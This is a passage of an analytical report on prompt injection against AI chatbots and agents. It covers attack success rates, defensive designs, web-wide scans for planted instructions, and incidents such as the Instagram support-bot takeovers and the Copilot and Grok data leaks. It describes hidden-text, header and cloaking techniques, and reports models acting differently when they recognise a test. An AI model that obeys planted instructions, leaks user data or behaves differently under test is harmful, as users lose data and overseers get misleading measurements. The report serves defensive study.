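Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the original competition, which the security company Gray Swan organised. Their co-authors include staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The competition was valuable because it let outsiders attack the models, but it was not independent of the companies that make them.

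An average can also hide one attack that works unusually well. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one type of direct attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the new rate could still be far above the 0.05% average. OpenAI also says its latest model scores above 97% on several tests of indirect injection in browsers and developer tools. Those tests are now too easy to show much further progress.

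According to 鲍, OpenAI has noticed that its newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and that they sometimes mistake an ordinary obstacle in the test for a prompt injection. If a model is more suspicious in tests than in everyday use, its published rate of successful injections will be too low.

Most of these tests concern AI agents with tools, and an attack typically counts as successful if the agent takes a forbidden action. They do not measure whether a chatbot recommends the wrong product. A test that checked only whether the model obeyed would record a successful defence when a model noticed an injected instruction and then marked down the brand, as Claude Opus 4.6 appears to have done.

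### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that all of *n* attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

Against a defence that stops 99% of attacks, ten attempts give an attacker a 9.6% chance of at least one success, 100 attempts give 63%, and 500 give more than 99%. An attacker who can keep trying and needs only one success will therefore probably get through.

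Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model on a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The gap probably exists because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. For example, if an attack always worked in 5% of scenarios and never worked in the rest, its success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after 100. Repeated attempts may also succeed more often than they would if they were independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal, unless the provider notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

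Success rates should be reported with the number of attempts, because a low rate per attempt can still mean that an attacker often succeeds. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models, gives a success rate of 0.41% for injection in coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. The attacker adapted its approach and had 200 attempts per scenario. If the 0.41% is a rate per attempt, it means an average of 0.8 successes per scenario.

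Safeguards outside the model can lower the success rate of injections without bringing it near zero. VentureBeat gives figures from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. These two percentages correspond to 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, in which case the safeguards made the difference in only three.

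Unlike someone who repeatedly attacks one target, someone who plants an instruction on a web page normally cannot see the chatbots' answers and has little chance to learn from failures. But one page can reach many people. If 100,000 people's chatbots read the page and each has a 1% chance of following the instruction, the expected number of people who get a manipulated answer is 1,000, whether or not the chatbots' failures are independent. A 1% risk may be acceptable to a person choosing earbuds but not to a person making a bank transfer.

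### Whether training can solve the problem

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. In a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that month, David C reached a similar conclusion and advised operators to limit the damage instead. Schneier had gone further in August, writing that no AI agents were secure against these attacks and that most developers were pretending the problem did not exist (quoted in Willison, 2025).

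Anthropic's results since then are the best argument for more optimism. Boris Cherny, who works on its coding agent Claude Code, said Opus 5 resists injection better than any of the company's earlier models. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes a post in which he said that the success rate of injections drops to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes for injection and Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature.

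Cherny was describing a whole system, so even he was not claiming that training alone solved the problem. His critics could accept the number and still disagree about what it proves, because tests can show that known attacks rarely work but not that nobody will find a new one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare the problem to one in image recognition, where researchers have tried for more than a decade to stop small, deliberate changes to a picture from fooling a model. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current language models.

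Schneier's statement that no agents are secure is still right if "secure" means guaranteed to resist injected instructions. But it poorly describes how often attacks work, because measured success rates have fallen a great deal since he made it.

### Limiting what an injection can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose giving up some of an agent's flexibility in return for a guarantee. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs:

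- **Action selector:** The model chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as giving a customer the link to their last order, and never receives the results.
- **Plan then execute:** The model settles on a list of actions before it reads any outside text. An injection cannot add an action, but it can change the content of one, such as the wording of an email.
- **Map-reduce:** A separate copy of the model reads each document and can return only a restricted answer, such as a number. A second step combines the answers.
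- **Dual LLM:** One model can use tools but never reads outside text, and another reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes values between them without revealing the content to the first model.
- **Code then execute:** The model writes a program for the whole task in advance, and the program uses models without tools to process outside text.
- **Context minimisation:** The software removes text once it has served its purpose. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's request into a database search and then delete the request, so that a hidden demand for a discount would be gone before the chatbot wrote its reply.

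These designs suit chatbots with a narrow job. A customer-service chatbot can often manage with a fixed list of actions, but a personal assistant that must respond to whatever it finds in an inbox cannot plan every step in advance. The guarantee is also limited, because the plan-then-execute design ensures that an email goes to the right person but does not stop an attacker from controlling what it says.

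Resistance to injected instructions matters most for recommendations. A chatbot that only reads reviews and answers questions doesn't need to send messages or spend money, so an operator can prevent the worst outcomes by removing those tools. But a planted review could still make the chatbot praise the wrong earbuds, because that attack only has to change the answer.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the map-reduce design for a product recommender. For the earbuds, separate copies of the model could each read one review and return a score from 1 to 5, and ordinary software would average the scores. If 24 honest reviews average 3.0 and a planted one gets a 5, the average rises only to 3.08. If a single model read all 25 reviews, the planted one might decide the whole recommendation.

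An injected instruction would then achieve no more than a fake five-star review. A seller could still raise the average to 4.0 by posting 24 fake reviews. The shopper would also lose details that a score cannot convey, such as that the earbuds sound good but fall out during a run. If the operator restored such details by having a model summarize the full reviews, an injected instruction could again influence the summary.

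## How often injected instructions appear on the public web

Injected instructions are rare on the public web. In the most detailed count so far, about eight pages in every million contained one. Most were meant to confuse, repel or detect automated visitors, and few were meant to change what a chatbot recommends.

### How researchers counted them

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched for injected instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a named address such as shop.example.com, and one large website can have several.

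The search had three stages:

1. The researchers collected phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier studies and industry reports, then added variants with different verbs and nouns. This gave them 3,963 phrases.
2. Software looked for the phrases in each page's code and in its HTTP headers, which are short lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display.
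3. Two reviewers checked the matches in groups, opened representative pages and looked individually at whatever was still unclear.

The third stage was needed because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. It reduced the Common Crawl matches from 27,860 to 12,075. The researchers counted every match in a header as genuine because these phrases have no ordinary use there.

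They also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which can find sites that no other page links to.

| Source | Confirmed instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| All three, without duplicate hosts | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

Only the Common Crawl row can be used to estimate how common the instructions are. The estimate is about 8 pages per million and one host in 87,000. The Censys and Shodan searches returned only matching pages, so those rows have no total to compare the matches with.

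A few people account for much of the count. The 15,387 instances use 363 distinct wordings, and 54 wordings cover 95% of instances. One wording, which tells an AI to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the combined host total, but on about one page each. Five others among the ten most common were each on one or two hosts but together appeared on about 3,400 pages. A single site owner who adds a line to every page can therefore noticeably raise the page count.

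### Who writes the instructions, and why

Site owners placed 80.6% of the injected instructions found in Common Crawl. Another 17.6% were in material that other people supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings. Users' comments and posts, the category closest to customer reviews, contained only 1.8%, or 220 instances on 81 hosts. Planted reviews worked in the simulated shop, but this count is little evidence that people post them widely.

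Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 instances by aim:

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems | 8,894 | 1,864 | Produce random or endless output |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this text or train on it |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale phrase in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
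| Manipulate reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Recommend, cite or praise something |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys |

The rows add up to 20,249 because one instruction can have several aims.

The paper classifies disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two are hard to separate. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 had disruptive instructions and 1,795 had protective ones, so at least 1,617 had both. One site asks for random numbers and then says that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. On sites like this, the request for nonsense is probably aimed at companies that collect text for AI training, not at people who use chatbots.

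Instructions meant to detect bots are more clearly defensive. Some job advertisements tell any AI writing an application to include a particular phrase, so the employer can spot automated applicants. A smaller group, 598 instructions on 18 hosts, are traps that tell an AI agent to do something that reveals it, such as contacting an address the site owner monitors.

Site owners have a reason to try this, because AI agents do not consistently respect robots.txt, the file normally used to tell automated visitors to stay away. But an injected instruction applies equally to a company copying the whole site and a chatbot summarising one page for a reader, and if it works, the reader gets nonsense. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that the instructions cause more friction than control, and argue for access rules that are machine-readable and enforceable.

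The 1,521 attempts to manipulate reputation matter most to shoppers. They appeared on 1,257 pages. Even if all of those pages had come from Common Crawl, they would make up about one in a million of its pages. The largest group, 1,040 instances on 35 hosts, promoted a product or other content. Two hosts accounted for all 542 demands that AI systems cite a page as a source. There were also 502 requests for positive reviews and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate.

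The reputation category leaves out some commercial instructions. One host had 1,262 instructions for AI systems to send users to a particular website, and another had 541 copies of a demand to be treated as the authoritative source on its topic. Together these exceed the category's total of 1,521, so the researchers must have put at least some of the redirections in a different category, probably the "unclear" one.

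Instructions of all kinds were less common on the 10,000 most popular websites, and rates rose sharply outside the top 100,000. Rates were elevated on shopping and job sites, including some of the more popular ones, and low on bank and airline sites.

### Where the instructions are and how long they stay

About 70% of the instances were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Headers held 7,887, just over half of all instances. The rest of this group were in comments in the page's code, metadata such as the description used for link previews, and structured data, which gives search engines facts about a page in a fixed format.

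The other 4,608 instances were in ordinary page elements. In January 2026 the researchers loaded these pages in a browser and found that 2,703 of the instructions were hidden, for example in tiny type or in text the same color as the background. Only 236 were visible, and most of the rest were no longer there.

The test for concealment was broad. Text counted as hidden if its contrast ratio was below 4.5 to 1, the usual accessibility minimum for normal text, although many people can read somewhat fainter text. So did text outside the visible part of the window, which may include text a reader could scroll to.

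Many of the planted instructions may never have entered a consumer chatbot's context. Nearly two-thirds of the instances were in headers, JSON data or script comments, which are hidden from people but may not reach a chatbot either. The search services that Chen, Canini and colleagues tested appeared to discard script blocks, where websites normally put structured data in the JSON format. Whether headers reach a model depends on the software that fetches the page.

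Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive to see how long injected instructions last. Among pages with a copy from three months earlier, 93.1% already contained an injected instruction. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months earlier and 65.8% for copies from a year earlier.

Many of the instructions were old, but these figures do not measure how long a typical one lasts, because the sample included only pages that still had an instruction in October 2025. It left out any instructions that site owners had removed before then. By January 2026, about three months after the crawl, 34% of the instructions in ordinary page elements were gone, in some cases because a job advertisement had expired or a form had changed.

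### How often models obeyed them

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models would follow the injected instructions found on the web. They drew 100 differently worded instructions at random, with one page for each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. They read all the outputs and found that the model had followed the injected instruction in 81, or about 1.6%.

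| Format | What the model received | Obeyed | No usable output | Obeyed, leaving out failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's text, without its code | 3.9% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as displayed | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| HTML | The page's full code | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% |
| Raw response | The full code and the headers | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.2% |

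The last column is calculated from the published rates.

The researchers attribute the higher rate for plain text to the loss of page structure. In HTML, the code that hides an instruction gives the model a clue that the text is not part of the article. Converting the page to plain text removes that code, so the instruction looks like any other sentence.

Many pages in the HTML and raw formats exceeded some models' context windows, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. These failures shouldn't be mistaken for resistance to injection, as the paper warns, but they explain little of the gap between formats. Leaving them out raises the HTML rate only from 1.1% to 1.4%. Length could still matter because one sentence may have less influence in a very long input.

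Small models (up to 8 billion parameters) were the most vulnerable, following the injected instructions in 4.2% of all runs and 8.0% of plain-text runs. The other groups' overall rates were between 0.6% and 1.2%. The published figures imply that only about four of the 81 successes came from a larger or closed-source model reading anything other than plain text. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, followed the instructions in 5 of 800 runs. The study did not include Claude or Gemini.

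The closed-source models pointed out the injection in about a quarter of their runs, compared with 4.8% for small models. In six runs, a model identified the instruction but obeyed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

The 1.6% does not cleanly measure how often models follow instructions they have read, because converting a page to plain text normally removes headers, metadata and comments, along with any instructions in them. The paper does not report how many of the 100 instructions remained in each format. If many were missing from the plain text, the success rate for those that remained would be higher than 3.9%.

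The test also covered only summaries. An agent that can send messages or spend money might be more or less vulnerable, depending on its safeguards. The researchers did not report a separate success rate for instructions that promote a product. A slightly too favourable description of some earbuds would be harder to notice than random numbers in a summary.

If a chatbot reads ten pages picked at random from Common Crawl before it answers, the chance that at least one contains an injected instruction is roughly 1 in 12,000. If the model follows such an instruction 1.6% of the time, about one answer in 800,000 is affected, usually by nonsense. The real figure could be quite different, because chatbots do not pick pages at random and the 100 test instructions were not weighted by how common they are.

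### What other scans found

In April 2026, Google published a scan of monthly editions of Common Crawl, each containing 2–3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge the intent of each match and then reviewed the results by hand. As in the academic study, most of the initial matches were educational material about prompt injection.

Google describes several kinds of instruction but does not say how many it found of each. Some were pranks, such as telling an AI to change its tone. Others promoted a business or were meant to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found few attempts to steal data, all unsophisticated, and the example it shows is a site owner's experiment. It also found commands to delete a user's files, which it thinks were unlikely to succeed.

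Some of the instructions Google found were meant to help readers by having an AI add relevant context to its summary. Unit 42's report on web-based prompt injection opens with a similar instruction for AI agents to treat the article's examples as educational and not follow them. A count based on wording alone could easily include such instructions, though they are not prompt injection in the usual sense if they serve the user's interests.

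Google's most quoted result is a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. The percentage means little without the underlying counts, because a rise from 25 cases to 33 and one from 2,500 to 3,300 are both 32%. If nothing had changed, a difference as large as the one between 25 and 33 would still arise by chance roughly a third of the time. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a rise from 2,500 to 3,300, but a few site owners who each added a line to hundreds of pages could still have caused it.

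Unit 42 gives percentages too, without the number of pages behind them. They come from its telemetry, the data that its company's security products collect. Its results differ from those of Khodayari and colleagues in two important ways:

- **Aim:** Unit 42 put 14.2% of cases under data destruction. In the academic study, only 157 of 15,387 instances (1%) contained destructive or similar commands.
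- **Visibility:** The most common placement in Unit 42's data was plain visible text, at 37.8%. Khodayari and colleagues found only 236 visible instances, less than 2% of their total.

The two studies looked at different material. Half of the instances in the academic study were in headers, which none of Unit 42's placement categories covers. A security company's telemetry may also contain more suspicious pages than a general crawl. Without totals, nobody can work out from the 14.2% how common destructive instructions are.

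Unit 42 rates severity by intent, so one of its "critical" cases is a copyright notice on a personal website that also asks for a company's contact details. Its other cases include a page that tried to get an agent to buy running shoes and a spa's website that asked for reviews with nothing negative in them.

The security company Forcepoint published its findings in the same week as Google. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes ten live websites found by searching for four common phrases. Their apparent aims include stealing keys, deleting files, diverting visitors and collecting donations. Sewani does not say how many pages Forcepoint searched or name any victims.

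Several of the ten cases could have a more innocent explanation than the one Sewani gives. The page he lists under key theft also tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag", which is what hacking contests call a hidden answer. The page may be a puzzle whose author wanted to stop players from using AI. Another instruction is in a comment labelled "AI funnies". Sewani suggests that the label is meant to fool anyone who inspects the code, but the instruction may be a joke.

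He also treats wording reused across sites as a sign of organised tools. But Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse and no evidence of coordination, and people can easily copy a well-known phrase. The vendors' reports are also not always separate evidence. Sewani's report and Unit 42's both include a website with instructions for AI agents to send $5,000 through a payment link.

Forcepoint and Unit 42's parent company both sell protection against these attacks, so they have a commercial reason to stress the most alarming cases. That does not make their examples false, and anyone could have checked the pages they list, but neither company gives a figure for how common such cases are. News coverage can also make the attacks seem more common than they are. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers the Google and Forcepoint reports, describes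 the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, although the rate is only about eight pages per million.

### Scans since April 2026

Later scans have covered narrower parts of the web. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study for the security company Signals Corps, covers the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition. Andrews found 7,959 sites with a header meant for AI systems. Almost all of these headers were harmless pointers to other resources, such as a file with information for AI agents. Thirty sites had injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

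Her result cannot show whether header injections have become more or less common since October 2025. She searched a smaller part of the crawl and counted sites, and Khodayari and colleagues do not separately report how many Common Crawl hosts had header injections.

Andrews also tested such headers on three Claude models running in the coding agent Claude Code. The models found the headers but did not act on them by default. When the user told them to follow the site's directions, they acted on the headers in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs is a small sample, but the result makes sense because the user had given the site's text authority it would not otherwise have had.

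Two other scans looked at llms.txt, a file in which a website can provide information for AI systems. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* covers 584,107 of these files and reports prompt injections in "a few". Signals Corps found injection attempts on two of 113,457 sites, according to a summary published alongside Andrews's article. Very few people seem to put injected instructions in these files, even though a file written for AI to read would be an obvious place for them.

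### What the searches miss

A keyword search finds only the wording it looks for, so the true number of injected instructions must be higher than the confirmed number. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. Their method could miss instructions in languages other than English, instructions in images, and deliberately disguised text. It could also miss text that a script adds after the page loads, which is one of the methods used on the scam page written for AI ad reviewers.

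The search phrases also affected which styles of injection the search found. The paper reports that 99% of the instances are attempts to replace the model's current task, and suggests that defences should look for such commands first. But many of the search phrases were commands of that kind, so a high share was almost guaranteed. The search could have missed a polite request to rank one brand of earbuds first, or the requests in the pre-filled links that Microsoft counted, which mostly ask a chatbot to remember a company. Commercial attempts at influence may therefore be underrepresented.

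Nobody knows how many instructions the searches missed. If Khodayari and colleagues found only one in ten, the true rate would be about 80 pages per million, still less than 0.01%.

Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawling, which excludes most social media. Google says that people have seen prompt injections on social media and that it is leaving them for a separate study. Common Crawl also excludes private material that many AI assistants read, such as emails, shared documents and support tickets, so a count of public pages doesn't measure how common injected instructions are there.

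A website can also show AI agents a different page from the one other visitors see, a practice called cloaking. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. Some sites therefore already sort their visitors, though this doesn't show that they changed the page for the crawler. An attacker could use the same information to send an instruction only to a particular company's chatbot, and an archive like Common Crawl would then contain only the harmless version of the page.

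Even a complete count of pages containing injected instructions would not measure how often people's chatbots encounter them, because a page at the top of the search results for a popular question matters far more than thousands of pages that nobody visits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, that manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. Each would add very little to a page count. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service.

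### Why a rise in planted text is not a rise in harm

An increase in planted instructions causes more harm only if chatbots read them, obey them and do something that affects a person. For example, if the number of planted instructions grew by 32% while better models halved the share obeyed, the number obeyed would fall by about a third. The type of instruction also matters, since a thousand more requests for random numbers would do less damage than one successful request for a bank transfer.

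Google nevertheless expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. It argues that attackers weigh the effort an attack takes against what they could gain. Prompt injection used to be difficult, and a hijacked AI system often could not reliably carry out a harmful action. Agents can now do more, which makes them more valuable targets, and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

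The argument is plausible, and it also means that harm could rise even if no one plants new instructions. Many of the instructions in Common Crawl were at least a year old. A chatbot that can only write a summary can't carry out an old command to delete files or send money, but an agent with access to files or payments could if it read the same page.

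## Documented incidents and what they establish

In the largest documented case of criminals harming people by manipulating a chatbot, they took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts in spring 2026, probably without using prompt injection. Most other well-documented cases are demonstrations by researchers or planted instructions with no known victim.

### Cases by who acted

For each case, the table gives the furthest step (planted, read, obeyed or somebody affected) that public evidence supports. All the cases were public by August 2026.

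| Who acted | Case | Route | Furthest step shown | People known to be harmed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pranksters | Recruitment company's Twitter bot, 2022 | Public messages to the bot | Obeyed: it revealed its instructions and posted a threat | None | – |
| Businesses | "Summarize with AI" links from 31 companies, February 2026 | Pre-filled links | Planted | None | Microsoft says Copilot blocks known patterns |
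| A litigant | Connecticut court filings, July 2026 | Hidden text in documents | Planted | None | The judge withdrew his right to file electronically |
| A scammer | Page advertising "military glasses", December 2025 | Hidden text in a web page | Planted | None | – |
| Researchers | Skill advertised on Instagram, June 2026 | Agent skill that loaded a web page | Obeyed: they gained control of over 26,000 agents | None | – |
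| Researchers | Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2026 | Link | Obeyed: emails and login codes could leak | None | Microsoft fixed it |
| Researchers | Copilot Personal, August 2026 | Link, and separately a web page | Obeyed: data from connected accounts leaked | None | Microsoft fixed it after eight months |
| Researchers | Grok, August 2026 | Web page | Obeyed: personal data and chats leaked | None | No fix by 20 August |
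| Criminals | Instagram's AI support assistant, April–May 2026 | Messages to the assistant | Somebody affected: hackers took over accounts | Up to 20,225 | Meta disabled the tool |
| An unidentified thief | AI-controlled cryptocurrency wallet, May 2026 | Unclear | Somebody affected: reported loss of $175,000 | The wallet's owner | – |

Most documented cases of a chatbot obeying an injected instruction come from researchers, because they can repeat a test and record the output. When a business or scammer plants an instruction, outsiders can usually find only the instruction itself, because any answers it influenced are in other people's private conversations.

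The wallet theft may be the clearest example of a criminal profiting from prompt injection, but the evidence is weak. It comes from ThreatCluster's *Prompt Injection Attacks Surge, Targeting AI Systems in 2025*, an automatically compiled timeline that attributes the loss to prompt injection without naming the wallet's owner. The timeline also credits the security company CrowdStrike with documenting attacks "targeting over 90 organizations", which does not show how many lost anything.

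### How hackers took over the Instagram accounts

Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March 2026. It was meant partly to help people locked out of their accounts.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains the fault. A locked-out user could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. A bug kept the software from checking that the email address belonged to the account, so it sent the link to whatever address the person gave. A stranger could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

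Krebs on Security (2026) reports that hackers used this to deface the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member with pro-Iranian images. The hackers also claimed to have taken short account names, whose total resale value they put at more than half a million dollars.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give a total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) puts the total at "at least" 20,225. But Meta told Nebraska that its count of 37 people in that state was an upper bound, since the accounts' real owners may have made some of the resets. If Meta counted the same way elsewhere, 20,225 is also a maximum for the period it examined.

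That period may be too short. Maine's record dates the breach from 17 April, about six weeks before Meta discovered it on 31 May. But according to Telegram messages seen by the news site 404 Media and cited in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026), the flaw had existed for several months. Any accounts taken before 17 April might be missing from the total.

Tangermann also writes that the method let hackers complete two-factor authentication. This is probably wrong, because Meta says two-factor authentication prevented the login, and the hackers who published the method said it failed on accounts with that protection.

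Meta says that on the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links the tool had already sent. It then required every potentially affected account to pass a security check. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, attacks reportedly continued after the company announced a fix. Neither source explains the discrepancy.

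### Whether the takeovers were prompt injection

In a Reuters report carried by Inside Retail, experts called the method prompt injection. Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* instead uses "confused deputy", a term from the 1980s for a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Willison wrote that the case hardly qualified as prompt injection and advised companies not to build support bots that can hand over an account in one step.

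Willison and Malwarebytes have the better argument. The hackers made a request that a real owner who had lost access to an old email address might also have made, and the assistant's job was to help such owners. A model that always ranked its operator above its users could still have complied, because it had no way to tell the owner from a stranger. Checking the address in software would have stopped the attack whatever the model did, and Meta has promised to fix that check before it relaunches the tool.

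The case would count as direct injection if Meta's system prompt had told the assistant to use only the address on file and the hackers' messages had overridden that rule. Meta did not mention such a rule in its letter. It wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the bug was in a separate part of the code. Meta had a reason to prefer this explanation, since a missing check is easier to fix than a model that attackers can persuade to break its rules. Still, the explanation fits the hackers' own video, in which the assistant linked a new address when asked and sent a code there.

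The main fault was therefore that the assistant had too much authority and did too little to check identity. Several of the customer-service flaws that De Ceukelaire reported for bug bounties involved the same fault, but on Instagram criminals found such a weakness first.

If the takeovers count as prompt injection, criminals have used it against thousands of people. Otherwise, the only financial loss in the table is the wallet theft.

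### Data leaks that researchers demonstrated

In August 2026, two security companies showed within days of each other that a chatbot could send a user's private data to an outsider. Their demonstrations were much clearer cases of prompt injection than the Instagram takeovers, but neither company found anyone outside its own tests who had lost data.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) is about Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer chatbot. According to the United Nations University article *The AI That Ratted Itself Out*, clicking a malicious link could expose a user's data from connected services such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. The researchers extracted whole emails, including passwords that people had sent to themselves or colleagues. Separately, a web page could plant instructions in Copilot's memory, which remained there even after the user changed their password.

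Varonis reported the flaw in December 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 18 August 2026. Both companies say there is no evidence that attackers used the flaw. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a notice from that country's computer emergency team, also reports no evidence of active exploitation.

The Hacker News notes that the research names only Copilot Personal, and the UNU article says Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, was not affected. However, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported the flaw as one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) repeated this from Ars Technica. Varonis may have added to the confusion by writing in its introduction that the attack takes data "from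 enterprises".

Varonis also discovered SearchLeak, a separate flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that it could expose emails and authentication codes, and that Microsoft had fixed it by June. The Next Web writes that Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it, but Microsoft says only that it has no evidence of malicious use.

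The second August case involved Grok, xAI's chatbot. Researchers at Adversa AI showed that Grok could send a user's name, location and chat history to an outsider when the user asked it to process a malicious web page. Cyber Security News reports that this happened on the live website without a warning or a request for confirmation.

Adversa had told xAI about the problem on 3 June. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix and did not answer two follow-up messages in August. The researchers could still reproduce the leak on 19 August, and Ars Technica reported the next day that Grok was still leaking data. Microsoft took longer overall but released a fix before Varonis published, whereas Adversa's findings became public while Grok's users were still exposed.

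About 40% of roughly 20 attempts on Grok succeeded, but with so few attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The other attempts failed because Grok made technical errors while carrying out the instructions. No safeguard blocked them, so the failures are not a sign of resistance. Cyber Security News found no reported use by criminals.

A lack of known attacks is reassuring only to the extent that the company can detect them. In the Copilot demonstration, the stolen data left in what looked like ordinary browser traffic, so a customer monitoring their network would probably not have noticed. Microsoft may have better records, but it has not published them. Meta took about six weeks to discover that criminals were resetting passwords through its support tool.

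### Tools advertised to criminals

On 13 August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to use against AI agents. His article is based on *Notes from Underground*, published in July by Proofpoint, a security company whose products include email protection.

Proofpoint's researchers found people on closed criminal forums advertising software that generates emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injected instructions. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. The examples were meant to make an AI assistant send private files or passwords to the attacker.

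This is direct evidence that people are building and trying to sell such tools. Proofpoint does not report how many buyers there were, whether any buyer used a tool against a real target, or whether any assistant followed the injected instructions. It calls the methods "still experimental" and says it has not seen injection by email used regularly or at large scale. It also considers it debatable whether an AI agent would process the instruction in one sample file as the seller intended.

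Proofpoint's example of an attack that criminals have attempted is the scam advertisement that Unit 42 found, which is not known to have fooled any ad-checking system. Proofpoint suggests that criminals have been slow to adopt prompt injection because deceiving people still works well, so they have little reason to switch to deceiving AI systems. It expects that to change as companies deploy more agents.

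Other research on criminal forums also suggests caution about sellers' claims. Rapid7 studied AI products sold to criminals and found limited independent verification of what one well-known product can do. It also describes a market saturated with copycats using the name of WormGPT, a tool its creator shut down in 2023. These products are mostly chatbots without safety rules, not injection tools, but their buyers also have to judge a product from its advertisement.

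Sophos has seen more posts since January 2026 from criminals looking to hire or work with AI specialists, but found that only a limited number currently use generative AI in their toolkits. Interest seems to be growing faster than use, though forum posts are a weak measure of either because criminals with a working method may not discuss it.

### What public records contain

The Instagram takeovers are on official record because state laws required Meta to report a breach of personal data. Maine's entry lists dates and the number of people affected but describes the breach only as "Other", so a search for "prompt injection" would not find it, and someone counting AI incidents could miss it.

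Security agencies mainly record flaws. A flaw can receive a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, even if nobody has exploited it. Both Copilot flaws have CVE numbers, but the Grok flaw had none when it became public. A count of CVE numbers would therefore include two flaws that Microsoft has fixed but omit one that still worked.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. Its summaries are AI-generated, and a notice on each entry warns readers not to report the information as the OECD's official view. The entries can help someone find a case, but they are unreliable on what happened:

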